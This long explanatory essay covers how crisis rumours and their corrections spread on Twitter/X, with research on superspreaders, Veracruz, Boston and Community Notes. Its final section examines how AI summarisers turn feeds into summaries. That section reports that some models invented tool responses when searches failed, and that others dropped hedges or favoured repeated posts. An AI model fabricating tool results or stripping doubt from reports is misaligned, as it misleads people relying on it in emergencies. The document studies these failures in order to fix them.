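The best-known study of false news seems to suggest that false stories don't need large accounts to spread widely. For *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) started from stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. They searched Twitter for replies that linked to the fact-checks, then collected the retweets of the posts being replied to, which gave them about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Yet the people who spread false stories had fewer followers than those who spread true ones, and were less likely to be verified.

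So large accounts do not explain why false stories outperformed true ones. But the study's follower comparison does not show how much a large account adds to a particular rumour, because it covers everyone in a cascade, including those who only retweeted. If a curator with half a million followers posts a false report and 3,000 ordinary people retweet it, almost everyone who spread the report has a small following, even though they all got it from the curator. The difference in followers was also modest. For any given number of followers, the share of users below it differed by at most about ten percentage points between users who spread false stories and those who spread true ones.

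Vosoughi and colleagues also estimated that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, after allowing for the original poster's follower count, activity, account age and verified status. In the invented example, that would raise the repost rate from 1% to 1.7% and R from 0.2 to 0.34. The curator's total would rise from 12,500 views to about 15,200, a small gain compared with her 500-fold advantage over the witness. An appealing falsehood would gain more if people were already reposting more readily. If R had started at 0.5, the same 70% increase would more than triple the total.

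Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories travelled through longer chains and spread more broadly at each step. Larger cascades tend to be both longer and broader, whatever their content, so Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared, but false stories were still more infectious, meaning that people were more likely to pass them on. Matching by size does not make all cascades look alike, because differences remained between videos, pictures, news and petitions.

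In Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander argues that restraining "hubs", the accounts with very many followers, would be ineffective because it would slow true and false news equally. He compares it to closing concerts and sporting events in an epidemic. His argument assumes that hubs spread a good deal of both kinds of news. Restraining them in a crisis could hold back a lot of accurate information, since most of the rumours that Zubiaga and colleagues could settle were true.

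Neither result is specifically about emergencies. In Vosoughi and colleagues' data, politics had the most cascades of the seven main topics and natural disasters had the fewest. Many crisis rumours would also be missing from the data, because fact-checkers may never examine a warning that police deny within the hour.

### Accounts that do it repeatedly

Research on *superspreaders*, accounts whose unreliable posts repeatedly reach a wide audience, measures more directly how much a few accounts contribute. In *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022) took a 10% sample of public tweets from January to October 2020 and kept the 2.4 million that linked to any of 738 sources that fact-checkers considered untrustworthy. They ranked 47,012 accounts on their record in the first two months, then removed the accounts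 one at a time from the next eight months of data and counted how many retweets disappeared with each.

The ranking that best suited their purposes used the *h-index*, a measure borrowed from the assessment of scientists. An account scores 20 if at least 20 of its posts with untrustworthy links each got at least 20 retweets, so a single widely shared post has little effect on the score. The ten highest-scoring accounts were responsible for 34.6% of the retweets over the following eight months, and the top thousand for more than 70%.

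Ranking by followers worked much worse, and removing the ten most-followed accounts made almost no difference. Among the superspreaders, however, accounts with more followers tended to be responsible for more retweets (a rank correlation of 0.42). These findings suggest that most very large accounts seldom post links to such sources, but those that do can spread them widely.

One of the superspreaders was @Breaking911, a breaking-news account whose website was on the list of untrustworthy sources. Others were political commentators, media outlets and a group of lesser-known people with a median of about 14,000 followers. Untrustworthy sources made up only 3% to 7% of the links a typical superspreader posted, depending on the ranking, so such an account is hard to recognise from a few posts.

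The spread of health misinformation is similarly concentrated in a small share of accounts. In *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (2022), verified accounts were less than 6% of those posting vaccine content from low-credibility sources but received about 34% of the retweets. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. alone received 13.4%.

These percentages may overstate how much misinformation would disappear if the accounts were removed. DeVerna and colleagues' calculation assumes that all retweets of an account's posts would disappear with it, but some of those users might have found the same article through somebody else. The method also credits retweets to whoever posted first, as Twitter's data did, so it misses accounts that mainly amplify other people. The Monterrey curators retweeted dozens of posts by others, and a curator who spread a witness's mistake across the city that way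 would not appear in the ranking.

### The same rumour without the curator

Only part of this evidence is about curators in a crisis. Andrews and colleagues directly observed that a handful of accounts supplied most of the text that people copied. Such concentration is probably common. In *Dynamics of Collective Information Processing for Risk Encoding in Social Networks*, Fan, Wu and Mostafavi (2024) examined about 13 million tweets from a wildfire, a blizzard, two hurricanes and a power cut at Atlanta's airport. They scored users by how often others retweeted, quoted or replied to them, regardless of whether the posts were true, and gave more weight to attention from influential users. In every case a few users had very high scores and most had very low ones, and this held as more people joined in.

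Researchers can only infer how far a rumour would have spread without a particular curator. The low average for reposts suggests that curators matter a great deal, since a typical witness's post would reach only a few dozen people without them. But several curators often relay the same report within minutes, and their audiences overlap. Suppose that 70% of the people who see the curator's post in the invented example would have seen the rumour from another large account. Only 3,000 of her 10,000 first views are then new, and with reposts she adds about 3,750 views rather than 12,500. Removing her alone would do much less than removing every account like her. Even removing them all would not have stopped the Lakemba rumour from reaching the radio host's listeners, or the WestJet code from appearing on flight-tracking sites.

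A platform could measure the effect by hiding a curator's posts from a random half of her followers during a crisis and comparing how many people in each half saw the rumour. This would be hard to justify, because a hidden post might be a true warning. Outside researchers struggle even to repeat the older studies. Schafer, Duskin and colleagues (2024) assembled 1.81 million posts about 135 rumours for *ElectionRumors2022* while Twitter's data were still fairly open, and they say it has since become nearly impossible to estimate how communication on the platform changes over time. Some work continues. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, for example, reconstructs the repost trees of posts on X.

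Most of the figures in these studies come from Twitter before Musk bought it, when a post's first views depended largely on its author's followers. For accounts like the seven of October 2023, the simple model's follower count is a poor substitute for first views, and only X knows how many of those views came from its recommendations.

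## Why corrections come late, and why a quick denial can fail

The WestJet rumour faded soon after the airline denied it, and the Lakemba rumour faded soon after the police denied it. In the Mexican port of Veracruz, on 25 August 2011, the state governor denied a rumour four minutes after its best-known post appeared, but parents still emptied the city's schools.

### Four minutes in Veracruz

A few days later, the research blog Social Media Collective set out what had happened on Twitter.

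- 11:56: A user called @gilius_22 writes under the hashtag #verfollow that he can confirm a kidnapping. An armed group, he says, has taken five children from the Jorge Arroyo school. Twelve accounts retweet him, among them @VerFollow, a curator with more than 5,000 followers.
- 12:00: The governor, Javier Duarte, dismisses the rumour on Twitter.
- 12:05: Duarte adds that he supports freedom of expression, but that people should make sure information is reputable before they act on it.
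- About 15:00: Duarte announces that the state has found the sources of the misinformation and that they will face legal consequences under its terrorism law.

Zires Roldán (2017), in *Rumores en redes sociales en contextos de violencia*, reconstructed the panic from local newspapers. Some parents climbed over school walls to reach their children, cars collided outside the gates, and telephone networks failed under the load. Many children stayed at home the next day, and businesses reported a 70% loss of productivity.

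A correction can fail because it arrives after people have already acted on the rumour, or because most of those who heard the rumour never see it. Those who do see it may not believe whoever issued it.

The denial came four minutes after the 11:56 post, and few corrections will ever come faster, so delay measured from that post explains little of why it failed. Reach probably mattered more. The local government's Twitter account for reporting violence had about a sixth as many followers as some of the citizens who also reported it, and a parent who heard the news from a neighbour might not have looked at Twitter.

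Many residents also distrusted the government. They thought it routinely played down the violence, and #verfollow users mocked it with the phrase "nothing happens here". Duarte said in his denial that everything was in order, but people who already believed he would say this whatever had happened learned nothing from it. One user wrote that a rumour from #verfollow was more reliable than anything on television.

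@VerFollow's posts suggest that distrust played a part. According to Zires Roldán, the account first retweeted the kidnapping report without comment. It then asked for photographs and the names of schools, admitted nothing was certain and urged people not to cause panic. Two hours after the retweet, it declared the rumour confirmed because a police officer had supposedly said that the Zetas cartel had warned the governor to suspend classes. Users retweeted this message at least 39 times, although Duarte's denial had been public for nearly two hours.

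Nobody surveyed the parents, so it is unknown how many missed the denial and how many disbelieved it. Some may have thought the denial was probably true and gone to the school anyway, because fetching a child would take only a morning and staying at work could be far worse if the denial was wrong. Like the residents who fled Port Jervis, they did not need to be sure of the danger to act on it.

Official denials can work better elsewhere. Jun Zhuang, an engineer who studied American disasters, wrote in an article for the US National Science Foundation that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and other official accounts can stop rumours, especially when they act quickly (quoted in infoDOCKET's *How Rumors Spread on Social Media During Weather Disasters*, 2018). Residents in those disasters had less reason to suspect the authorities of hiding the danger.

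### A rumour older than the post

The timeline is misleading if the rumour did not start on Twitter. Zires Roldán read 28 accounts closely and recovered about 7,500 tweets posted under #verfollow over 22 hours, about 90% of them on the rumours. She also drew on the work of a local reporter, Ángel Trujillo. Teachers, head teachers and neighbours told him that the story was circulating before either of the people later arrested had posted anything. The headline of one of his articles put the rumour at 8:30 that morning.

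Other versions were on Twitter too. A few minutes before @gilius_22 posted, another user had written that ten children were missing from a different school. Talk of threats against schools had circulated for days, and real events supported it. Eleven days earlier, an armed group had thrown a grenade near the city's aquarium, killing one person. Helicopters had flown low over the city all night. That morning, a Volkswagen Beetle caught fire near some schools after a mechanical fault, and people took it for a car bomb.

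Duarte responded four minutes after one post, but the rumour may have started more than three hours before he responded, and by noon many parents had probably heard it from someone they knew. The clock times are also uncertain, because according to the official account, the rumour started on Twitter at about 10:30. The four-minute gap should still be right if the blog took both times from Twitter.

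People also took the effects of the panic as evidence that the rumour was true. One user asked why schools had let all their pupils go if it was only a rumour. Others pointed to the dead phone lines and to the soldiers guarding a main road as school ended. Some head teachers had rung parents and told them to come, which must have sounded like official confirmation. By then, anyone denying the original report also had to explain why the classrooms were empty.

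On #verfollow, sceptical messages outnumbered believing ones. Users asked who had seen the kidnapping, and a few posted photographs of schools where nothing was happening. Those who believed the rumour thought it absurd to ask for pictures in the middle of an attack. Sceptics may be overrepresented in the surviving tweets, because Zires Roldán did not recover them until 2014 and frightened users had deleted many of theirs. Still, many people were correcting the rumour on the hashtag while parents drove to the schools.

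### The arrests

Within two days the police had arrested Gilberto Martínez, who posted as @gilius_22, and Maruchi Bravo, a journalist who had written on Facebook that helicopters had fired on a school. The state accused them of terrorism, which carried a sentence of up to 30 years. Social Media Collective reported a third arrest soon afterwards. Some of those held said police had tortured them into signing confessions.

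The government also named sixteen accounts it was investigating. When Zires Roldán looked for them, ten no longer existed and three had deleted their posts from that day. Two of the remaining three had expressed doubts about the rumour, and the third had opposed spreading it. So the government had threatened at least three people who had not spread the rumour, and such people would have good reason to keep quiet in a future emergency.

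Human rights groups, the Catholic Church and other Twitter users campaigned for the release of Martínez and Bravo. The terrorism law fitted the case badly, so the state congress passed a new law against disturbing public order. The government then withdrew the charges, and the two left prison after 27 days. Global Voices' *Mexico* records one user's advice to avoid the new law by adding "unconfirmed" to any report of an attack. That would have been a good habit in August, but anyone who used the word only as legal protection would add it to every report, and readers could no longer use it to identify the weak ones.

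### Counting corrections after the Boston bombing

Two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013. For *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) collected about 10.6 million tweets from the following week and chose three false rumours. For each rumour, they labelled every distinct tweet as misinformation, correction or other, then gave all its copies the same label.

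| False rumour | Tweets spreading it | Corrections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl of eight died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US special forces or private security agents carried out the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| Sunil Tripathi, a missing student, was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

The story about the girl began with an accurate NBC News report that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later, a Twitter user assumed that the child was a girl and had been running, and four minutes after that someone attached a photograph of a different child. Only 33 people retweeted that post, but many people posted other versions of the story, so there was no single post to correct.

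Corrections of this rumour peaked at around the same hour as the rumour, but there were very few of them, and they died away while people were still sharing the story at a low level.

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 19 April, two users claimed that Boston police had named Tripathi as a suspect, and tweets accusing him rose from 40 per ten minutes to 4,690. Corrections were slower to appear but kept growing, and they had begun to overtake the rumour even before the real suspects' names came out at about 6:40. The announcement ended the rumour within a few hours. One plausible reason is that it told people who had done it, which they wanted to know, whereas the corrections about the girl offered nothing to replace the false story. But an answer is not always enough. The rumour about special forces came back even after the police had caught the surviving bomber, and the people correcting it seemed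 to be talking to each other rather than to those who believed it.

The ratios may exaggerate the imbalance. Starbird and colleagues found tweets about the girl by searching for both "girl" and "running", which would miss a correction that said only that the photograph was fake. Their collection also had gaps when traffic was heaviest.

An earlier study of the 2010 earthquake in Chile found about one correction for every tweet spreading a false rumour, which suggested that a crowd could correct itself. According to *Hold that RT* (2014), a news release about the Boston research, the Chilean study left out all retweets, so the two results may be compatible. If corrections are written fairly often but seldom retweeted, they will roughly match rumours in a count of original tweets but be far outnumbered once retweets are included.

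### Resolution comes after the rush

In the events of 2014 and 2015 that Zubiaga and colleagues studied, nearly all the true rumours settled on Twitter were confirmed in less than five hours, while many of the false ones took 15 to 20 hours to debunk. The team's explanation is that disproving a claim is harder than proving it. A single police statement can confirm a kidnapping, but disproving a rumour of one means accounting for the children at every school it names.

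Retweets of a post about an unsettled rumour surged in the first few minutes and fell away in less than 20. In the team's sample of conversations, which began with widely retweeted posts, no opening post denied a false rumour before it was disproved. Once it was disproved, replies denying the rumour outnumbered those supporting it, but by then most of the sharing was over.

Denials were also the least retweeted type of post, for true, false and unresolved rumours alike. The people who wrote them had fewer followers, relative to the number of accounts they followed, than the people who supported rumours. A typical denial therefore started with a smaller audience, and its readers were less inclined to pass it on.

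### Why people share the rumour but not the correction

*During disasters, active Twitter users likely to spread falsehoods* (University at Buffalo, 2018) describes a study led by Zhuang of four false rumours from Hurricane Sandy and the Boston bombing, including one that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded. Between 86% and 91% of the users who reacted to the rumours spread them by retweeting or liking a post, while between 1% and 9% expressed doubt. After Twitter users and news outlets had debunked the rumours, fewer than 10% of the users who had spread them deleted their retweets, and fewer than 20% posted a clarification.

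The study could not count people who saw a rumour, disbelieved it and did nothing, so the first figures make the public look more gullible than it was. The figures on deletion and clarification do not have this problem because they cover only people who had already spread the rumour, though some of those people may never have seen the correction.

Those who did see the correction had less reason to share it. Retweeting a warning takes a second and may protect a friend. By the time the correction arrives, the danger has passed, and sharing it means admitting a mistake to everyone who saw the first post. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that unverified stories spread partly because they are exciting, which a denial rarely is. A rumour can also give people a way to express what they feel. The false post about the girl in Boston ended by wishing her peace, so people could join in the mourning by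 retweeting it, but not by retweeting the correction.

Deleting a false post is easier and less embarrassing than correcting it, but it does not help people who have already read it. They may not notice that it has gone, and copies posted by other users can remain. Being corrected in public does not seem to make people more careful about what they post later. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, a 2026 study of nearly 58,000 posts, compared corrected users with people whose similar posts had received a proposed correction from volunteers that X never displayed.

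### How a note gets onto a post

Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write and rate notes, doesn't rely on people sharing corrections. X displays the note under the misleading post, so later readers can see both. The note must first be approved by people with different viewpoints, which should reduce distrust but takes time.

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers write and rate notes on X. Volunteers need a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. They start by rating other people's notes and earn the right to write their own. A writer marks a post as misleading or not misleading and explains why. Other volunteers then rate how helpful the note is, and X does not consider displaying it until it has at least five ratings.

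A simple majority is not enough, because one political camp could then outvote the other. X instead fits a statistical model to all the ratings. In simplified form, it is:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The viewpoints are numbers that the model estimates from people's ratings of other notes, without using their stated politics. Suppose one camp has positive numbers and the other negative ones. If only the positive camp likes a note, a positive viewpoint for the note can account for the high ratings, and its helpfulness score stays low. If both camps like it, viewpoint cannot account for the ratings, so the helpfulness score rises. X displays the note if this score is high enough. Otherwise the note stays hidden, and its status becomes permanent after two weeks.

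X displays only Community Notes that call a post misleading. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), in March 2022 X stopped giving any status to notes that verify a post, because raters often said the post did not need a note. X later resumed rating these notes but still does not let them earn the "Helpful" status required for display. This is a serious gap in a crisis, because if a witness correctly warns of a second attacker, volunteers who confirm the warning cannot put their confirmation under the post.

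### How late the notes are, and how few

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues analysed about 1.8 million notes. For posts that eventually got a helpful note, the median time from posting to the note's approval was 15.3 hours. The mean was 65.7 hours, because some notes came very late. Approval took a median of 6.2 hours after someone wrote the note, so more than half of a typical delay seems to come from waiting for someone to write one.

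These waits are long compared with how quickly posts spread. Starbird and colleagues note that the older study, which found that half of all retweets come within an hour, also found that three-quarters come within a day. On those figures, between half and three-quarters of the sharing is over before a typical note appears. Earlier research cited by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that a note cuts further sharing by about half, so a note at 15 hours would prevent between an eighth and a quarter of a post's total shares. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different periods, none of them specifically about emergencies.

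Most proposed notes never appear. In the same data, raters reached a verdict, favourable or not, on only 11.5% of notes. Mohammadi and colleagues, cited in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026), found that only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever displayed one, after an average of 26 hours. Health notes do no better, with raters finding 10.1% of them helpful in *Better with Experience* (2026). Many proposed notes are wrong or unnecessary, so a low rate is not bad in itself, but it means readers cannot take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is accurate.

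X has tried to direct volunteers to the posts that need notes. Since July 2024 users have been able to request a note, and after five requests X alerted its most successful writers. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that requests led to notes on only about 12% of the posts that had enough requests. Raters found these notes more helpful than others, partly because the writers chose the more misleading posts.

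Writing more notes does not help much if nobody rates them. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) finds that the number of notes rose by 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures imply that volunteers gave about as many ratings as before, but spread them over many more notes.

### Replies usually come first

People who want an answer sooner than a Community Note can provide one can ask Grok or read the replies. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, examined 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts. They trained a language model to find replies that challenged the post with a reason or evidence. For 99.4% of the posts, at least one such reply came before anyone had written a note. The median wait was six minutes for the reply and 9.7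 hours for the note.

The replies are less useful than this suggests. The model classified replies by whether they tried to correct the post, not whether the correction was right, and it was wrong about 9% of the time. The average post had more than a thousand replies, so a few errors among the early ones would be enough to make the first correction seem earlier than it was. Zhang and colleagues found replies linking to a fact-checking site under only 359 of the posts, and about half of those replies came before the first note.

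The model also detected at least one corrective reply within two hours under 79% of posts that had no notes or requests for notes. The number of corrective replies was more informative than whether a post had any. By the time a first note would typically have been written, posts that later displayed a note had a median of 15.5 corrective replies, compared with four for posts without any notes.

After the Boston bombing, Starbird's team hoped to build a tool that would alert people when others were disputing a tweet, without ruling on who was right, so they could look into it before retweeting. In Veracruz, such a tool would have flagged the kidnapping report almost at once, because users were already challenging it. It might also have flagged an accurate warning, because sceptics on #verfollow demanded photographs from anyone who reported an attack.

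## How an AI system turns a live feed into a summary, and where doubt is lost

A live-feed summariser has to turn a mixture of warnings, doubts and denials, like the one on #verfollow, into a few sentences. It usually works in five steps: collecting posts, ranking and selecting them, grouping those that report the same thing, writing the summary, and delivering it. Some products merge or skip steps, and an assistant may finish all of them within seconds of being asked a question.

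The shopping-centre alarm shows what can happen to an unverified alert on its way from feed to summary. Suppose the woman posts at 14:05 that someone may be shooting. The curator soon turns this into a report of a second gunman, and other accounts copy the curator. Someone asks an assistant about it at 14:20, and the police explain at 14:45 that shelves had collapsed.

### Collecting posts

The system first takes a query, such as a place and a period of time, and retrieves a set of posts and articles. *SoMe* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) in which language models do this with software tools. One tool finds posts on a topic, and another finds posts about a place within a given period. In one example, a search for posts about Beijing during a single hour returned 297. The researchers had already converted pictures and videos into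 captions and transcripts. A caption may accurately describe a burning building but omit that the video is two years old.

An unverified alert gets through this step easily because it contains the words people search for, but the denial may use different words. A search for "gunman" and the name of the shopping centre finds the curator's post but can miss a police statement about collapsed shelves, much as Starbird's team may have missed corrections by searching for "girl" and "running".

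Splitting texts up can also remove doubt before the system starts writing. CrisisFACTS, a research competition on summarising disasters, divides news articles into sentences and treats each as a separate item. A reporter might write in one sentence that police have confirmed none of the following reports, and in the next that a gunman is on the second floor. A system can then select the second sentence without the first.

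Xue and colleagues tested what models do when a search fails by making the tools return errors in 100 tasks that asked for recent events. DeepSeek-V3 invented a tool response in 13% of the tasks, and Kimi-K2 did so in 7%. Any events in such an answer are introduced errors, since there was no feed to inherit them from. Newer models may do this less often, and the software around the model can also detect a failed search and tell the user.

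The most useful precaution at this stage is to store each post with its author, its time and a link to any post it copies, and to store each extract with the sentences around it. Later steps will need these details. A system that discards them cannot, for example, detect that ten posts came from one person.

### Ranking and selecting

Next, the system cuts hundreds or thousands of posts to a set small enough for a model to read and a summary to cover. Some systems first sort the posts by subject. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (Ativo, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of sorting disaster tweets into categories such as infrastructure damage, urgent needs, and injured or dead people. The categories do not depend on whether a post is true, so a false report of a death belongs in the same category as a true one. Grouping them is reasonable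 for a sorting tool, provided that later steps do not treat its output as a list of confirmed deaths.

Other systems select the posts closest in meaning to the question, as one of the SoMe tools does. If someone asks whether there is a gunman in the shopping centre, the closest match may well be a post saying there is one, and a shop assistant's reply about the shelves may rank lower.

Ranking by engagement favours posts that curators have already amplified. At 14:20 the woman's cautious post may have a dozen reposts while the curator's version has thousands. Denials also rank lower, because people retweet them less than other posts. The curator's follower count can therefore influence an assistant's summary, even though the assistant has no followers.

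The model may then favour popular accounts again when it reads the selected posts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, and attributed each version to an invented source. Most models chose government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. Between two social media users, all the models tended to choose the one with more followers. A summariser that selects posts by engagement and also shows the model each author's follower count could give high-reach accounts an advantage both when it selects posts and when it summarises them.

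Preferring official sources would help in the shopping centre case once the police had spoken, but it would have done harm after Hurricane Katrina, when officials spread unsubstantiated reports.

One proposed remedy is to check whether a claim is plausible before it enters a report. Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026), in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, argue that existing systems implicitly treat all posts as equally plausible after sorting them. For posts about six earthquakes from 2014 to 2021, they gave a small language model each post along with US Geological Survey estimates of the strength of the shaking and the likely damage. The model rated the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The team ran this three times per post and averaged the results.

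They then divided the posts into four groups by whether plausibility and confidence were high or low, and had the model write a separate report on each group. An emergency manager could act on the plausible, high-confidence posts and send someone to check the plausible ones the model was less sure about.

The ratings varied from post to post, and some of the resulting reports differed noticeably from an ordinary summary. But Douglas and colleagues did not test whether plausible posts were more often true, so the results do not show that the method can separate true posts from false ones. Many of the confidence ratings were at or near 100, which the team attributes to a known tendency of language models to express too much confidence.

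They also describe a case that their method could get wrong. In March 2025 an earthquake in Myanmar brought down a high-rise building in Bangkok but did little structural damage elsewhere in the city. An accurate report of the collapse might have looked implausible against estimates for the whole region, and a system that filtered out implausible posts would then have wrongly rejected it. Such a system could also accept a false report of a collapsed school in a badly shaken town, because the report would fit the estimates well. There is no obvious equivalent of a shaking estimate for checking a report of a gunman in a shopping centre.

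### Grouping duplicates

Thousands of posts may report the same thing, so the system groups similar ones and passes on a single item for each group. In SoMe, one tool groups posts with similar enough meanings, and another has the model summarise each group. When there are too many posts to read, the model works from these summaries and may never see the original posts. If "may be shooting" becomes "shooting" in a group summary, the model cannot recover the doubt from that summary when it writes the final text.

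CrisisFACTS requires one item for each piece of information and a list of the posts or sentences that support it. The list is useful, but its length can exaggerate how much support the information has if some entries are copies of others.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the evidence, an alert of this kind has a 10% chance of being true. The odds are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that people are three times as likely to post such a report if the danger is real as if it is not. Each independent report then triples the odds:

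odds after n independent reports = (1/9) × 3ⁿ

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

| Independent reports | Odds that the alert is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

Five independent reports raise the probability that the alert is true to about 96%, but five copies of one report leave it at 25% because the copies add no evidence. A system that counts the copies as independent reports would also arrive at 96%. If it published a hundred such alerts with that confidence, about 75 would be false, rather than the roughly four expected at 96%.

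The two cases are extremes. Someone who reposts a warning may have heard the bangs too, so a repost can add a little evidence. People who write separately can also share a mistake. If five shoppers hear shelves fall and each independently posts about gunfire, all five reports depend on the same misleading noise, so they are good evidence of a loud noise but much weaker evidence of a gunman.

Grouping can also make the estimate too low. If five people see an attacker and describe him in similar words, a system that treats their posts as copies would put the probability at 25% instead of 96%. Removing every apparent duplicate would therefore prevent some false alarms but cause the system to miss some attacks.

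Language models seem to respond more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Schuster and colleagues tested this by giving models one answer from a government source and a different answer from social media users. When two users each supplied the same table of facts, the models' answers shifted towards the users by an average of about 34 percentage points, enough for all 13 models to favour them. When the table appeared twice under one user's name, the shift was still about 30 points. But when it appeared once under both users' names, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's answer.

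So showing each claim to the model once should prevent most of this error, but the model may then give too little weight to a line stating that two people separately reported the same thing. A summariser could avoid both problems by estimating the number of independent sources in a separate step, instead of leaving the model to infer it from the posts.

Schuster and colleagues also found that instructing the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Retraining one small model worked better. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, retraining cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government and social media sources conflicted.

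These experiments used invented facts in tidy tables, and the models had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, so the size of the effect may differ in a real feed. The team also offered "can't be answered" as a third option, which was arguably the right choice when two equally plausible claims conflicted. Nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of about 12% or less when the claims came with sources. On this evidence, a summariser that finds one post reporting a gunman and another denying it may simply pick one.

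Tracing copies to their origin is easy when users press the repost button and harder when they paraphrase, post screenshots or change the time, as Angela's rivals did in Monterrey. A news site that reports the gunman on the curator's word without naming the curator can also look like a second source. The Monterrey researchers proposed a tool to show whether the people reporting an event were connected, which would help in some of these cases. Where the origin remains unclear, the summary can still include a note that several posts may come from one person.

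### Writing the text

*Extractive* systems copy sentences from the feed, while *abstractive* systems write new ones. If an extractive system selects the woman's post, the summary keeps her "may be", but if it selects the curator's, the summary presents the second gunman as fact. An abstractive system can combine the two posts and drop her hedge. Most of the evidence on how often models drop hedges comes from medicine and science.

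Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 clinical documents and classified the certainty of 9,184 statements in them. The five levels ran from clear denials, such as "no evidence of" a disease, through "likely" and "possible" to conditions a doctor only planned to check for. Three models then summarised the documents for other clinicians and, in plain language, for patients. Without special instructions, the models preserved the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five statements into definite assertions. Explicit instructions to preserve uncertainty did not fully solve the problem.

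Some of the apparent changes may be mistakes in the benchmark, since the team used software to extract the statements and human reviewers judged only 82% of a sample correct. But random labelling mistakes would not obviously make the models' output look more definite, which was the main direction of the errors.

Summaries may be especially likely to lose casual expressions of doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that when models shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, conversational hedges became less common and formal ones somewhat more common. If the same pattern holds for crisis feeds, where witnesses mostly write conversationally, a summary might drop a witness's "I think" but keep a police officer's "alleged".

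Summaries can also broaden a claim without removing an obvious word of doubt. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers or abstracts. They looked for changes such as turning a statement about a certain number of patients into one about patients in general, or the past tense into the present. In a crisis, the same changes would turn "two residents smelled gas" into "residents smell gas", which suggests a larger, continuing leak.

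For full-length medical articles, the odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although Claude models generally did well. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the claims went beyond the text, not whether other evidence justified them, but people who ask for a summary usually expect it to stay within the text.

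Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with a plain request for a summary. Reducing the randomness of the models' output to its minimum cut the odds by 76%. Many consumer chatbots do not let users change that setting, but a company building a summariser can.

A summary can drop the source of a claim as well as the doubt about it. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM questions about up to 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The tools seldom invented names or figures. More often they added their own interpretation of a document or presented somebody's opinion as fact. For example, a senator's view of TikTok's dangers became a statement that TikTok was dangerous. In a crisis,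 a summariser would make the same error if it wrote "there is a second gunman" when the evidence was that a curator had said so.

Naming the source seems to reduce this error. NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, produced unsupported statements in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 10 of 25 for the other two tools combined. Citations may not explain the whole difference, because the tools also used different models and handled documents differently. The gap could also be partly chance, since there were few answers and one person judged them all. A citation also helps only if someone checks the source, because a summary can correctly cite a curator's post that contains a false report.

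Labelling unconfirmed claims is a more direct remedy, but as with the legal advice in Veracruz, the label is useless if it goes on every report. A more useful text for 14:20 would be:

"One person in the shopping centre posted at 14:05 that she had heard bangs and that someone might be shooting. Later posts about a second gunman appear to repeat her report. We found no police statement as of 14:20."

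Someone inside the building could still decide to leave based on this text, and would know how little evidence there was. But the text is far too long for a headline, and cutting it to "Second gunman reported" would remove nearly everything that makes it useful.

### Delivering the text

In the last step, the summary appears as a chat answer, a web headline or a phone message. The system can take in new posts until then, but the published text describes the feed at one moment. The example above is accurate at 14:20 and out of date at 14:45. Someone who receives a screenshot of it at 15:00 may conclude that the police are still silent.

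How long people keep seeing an outdated summary depends on the product. An assistant can give a different answer the next time someone asks, but a headline stays up until the system replaces it. AI services that send push alerts cannot count on people opening a second message. False rumours often take many hours to resolve, so most summaries written in the first hour of a false alarm will have no definitive denial to include.

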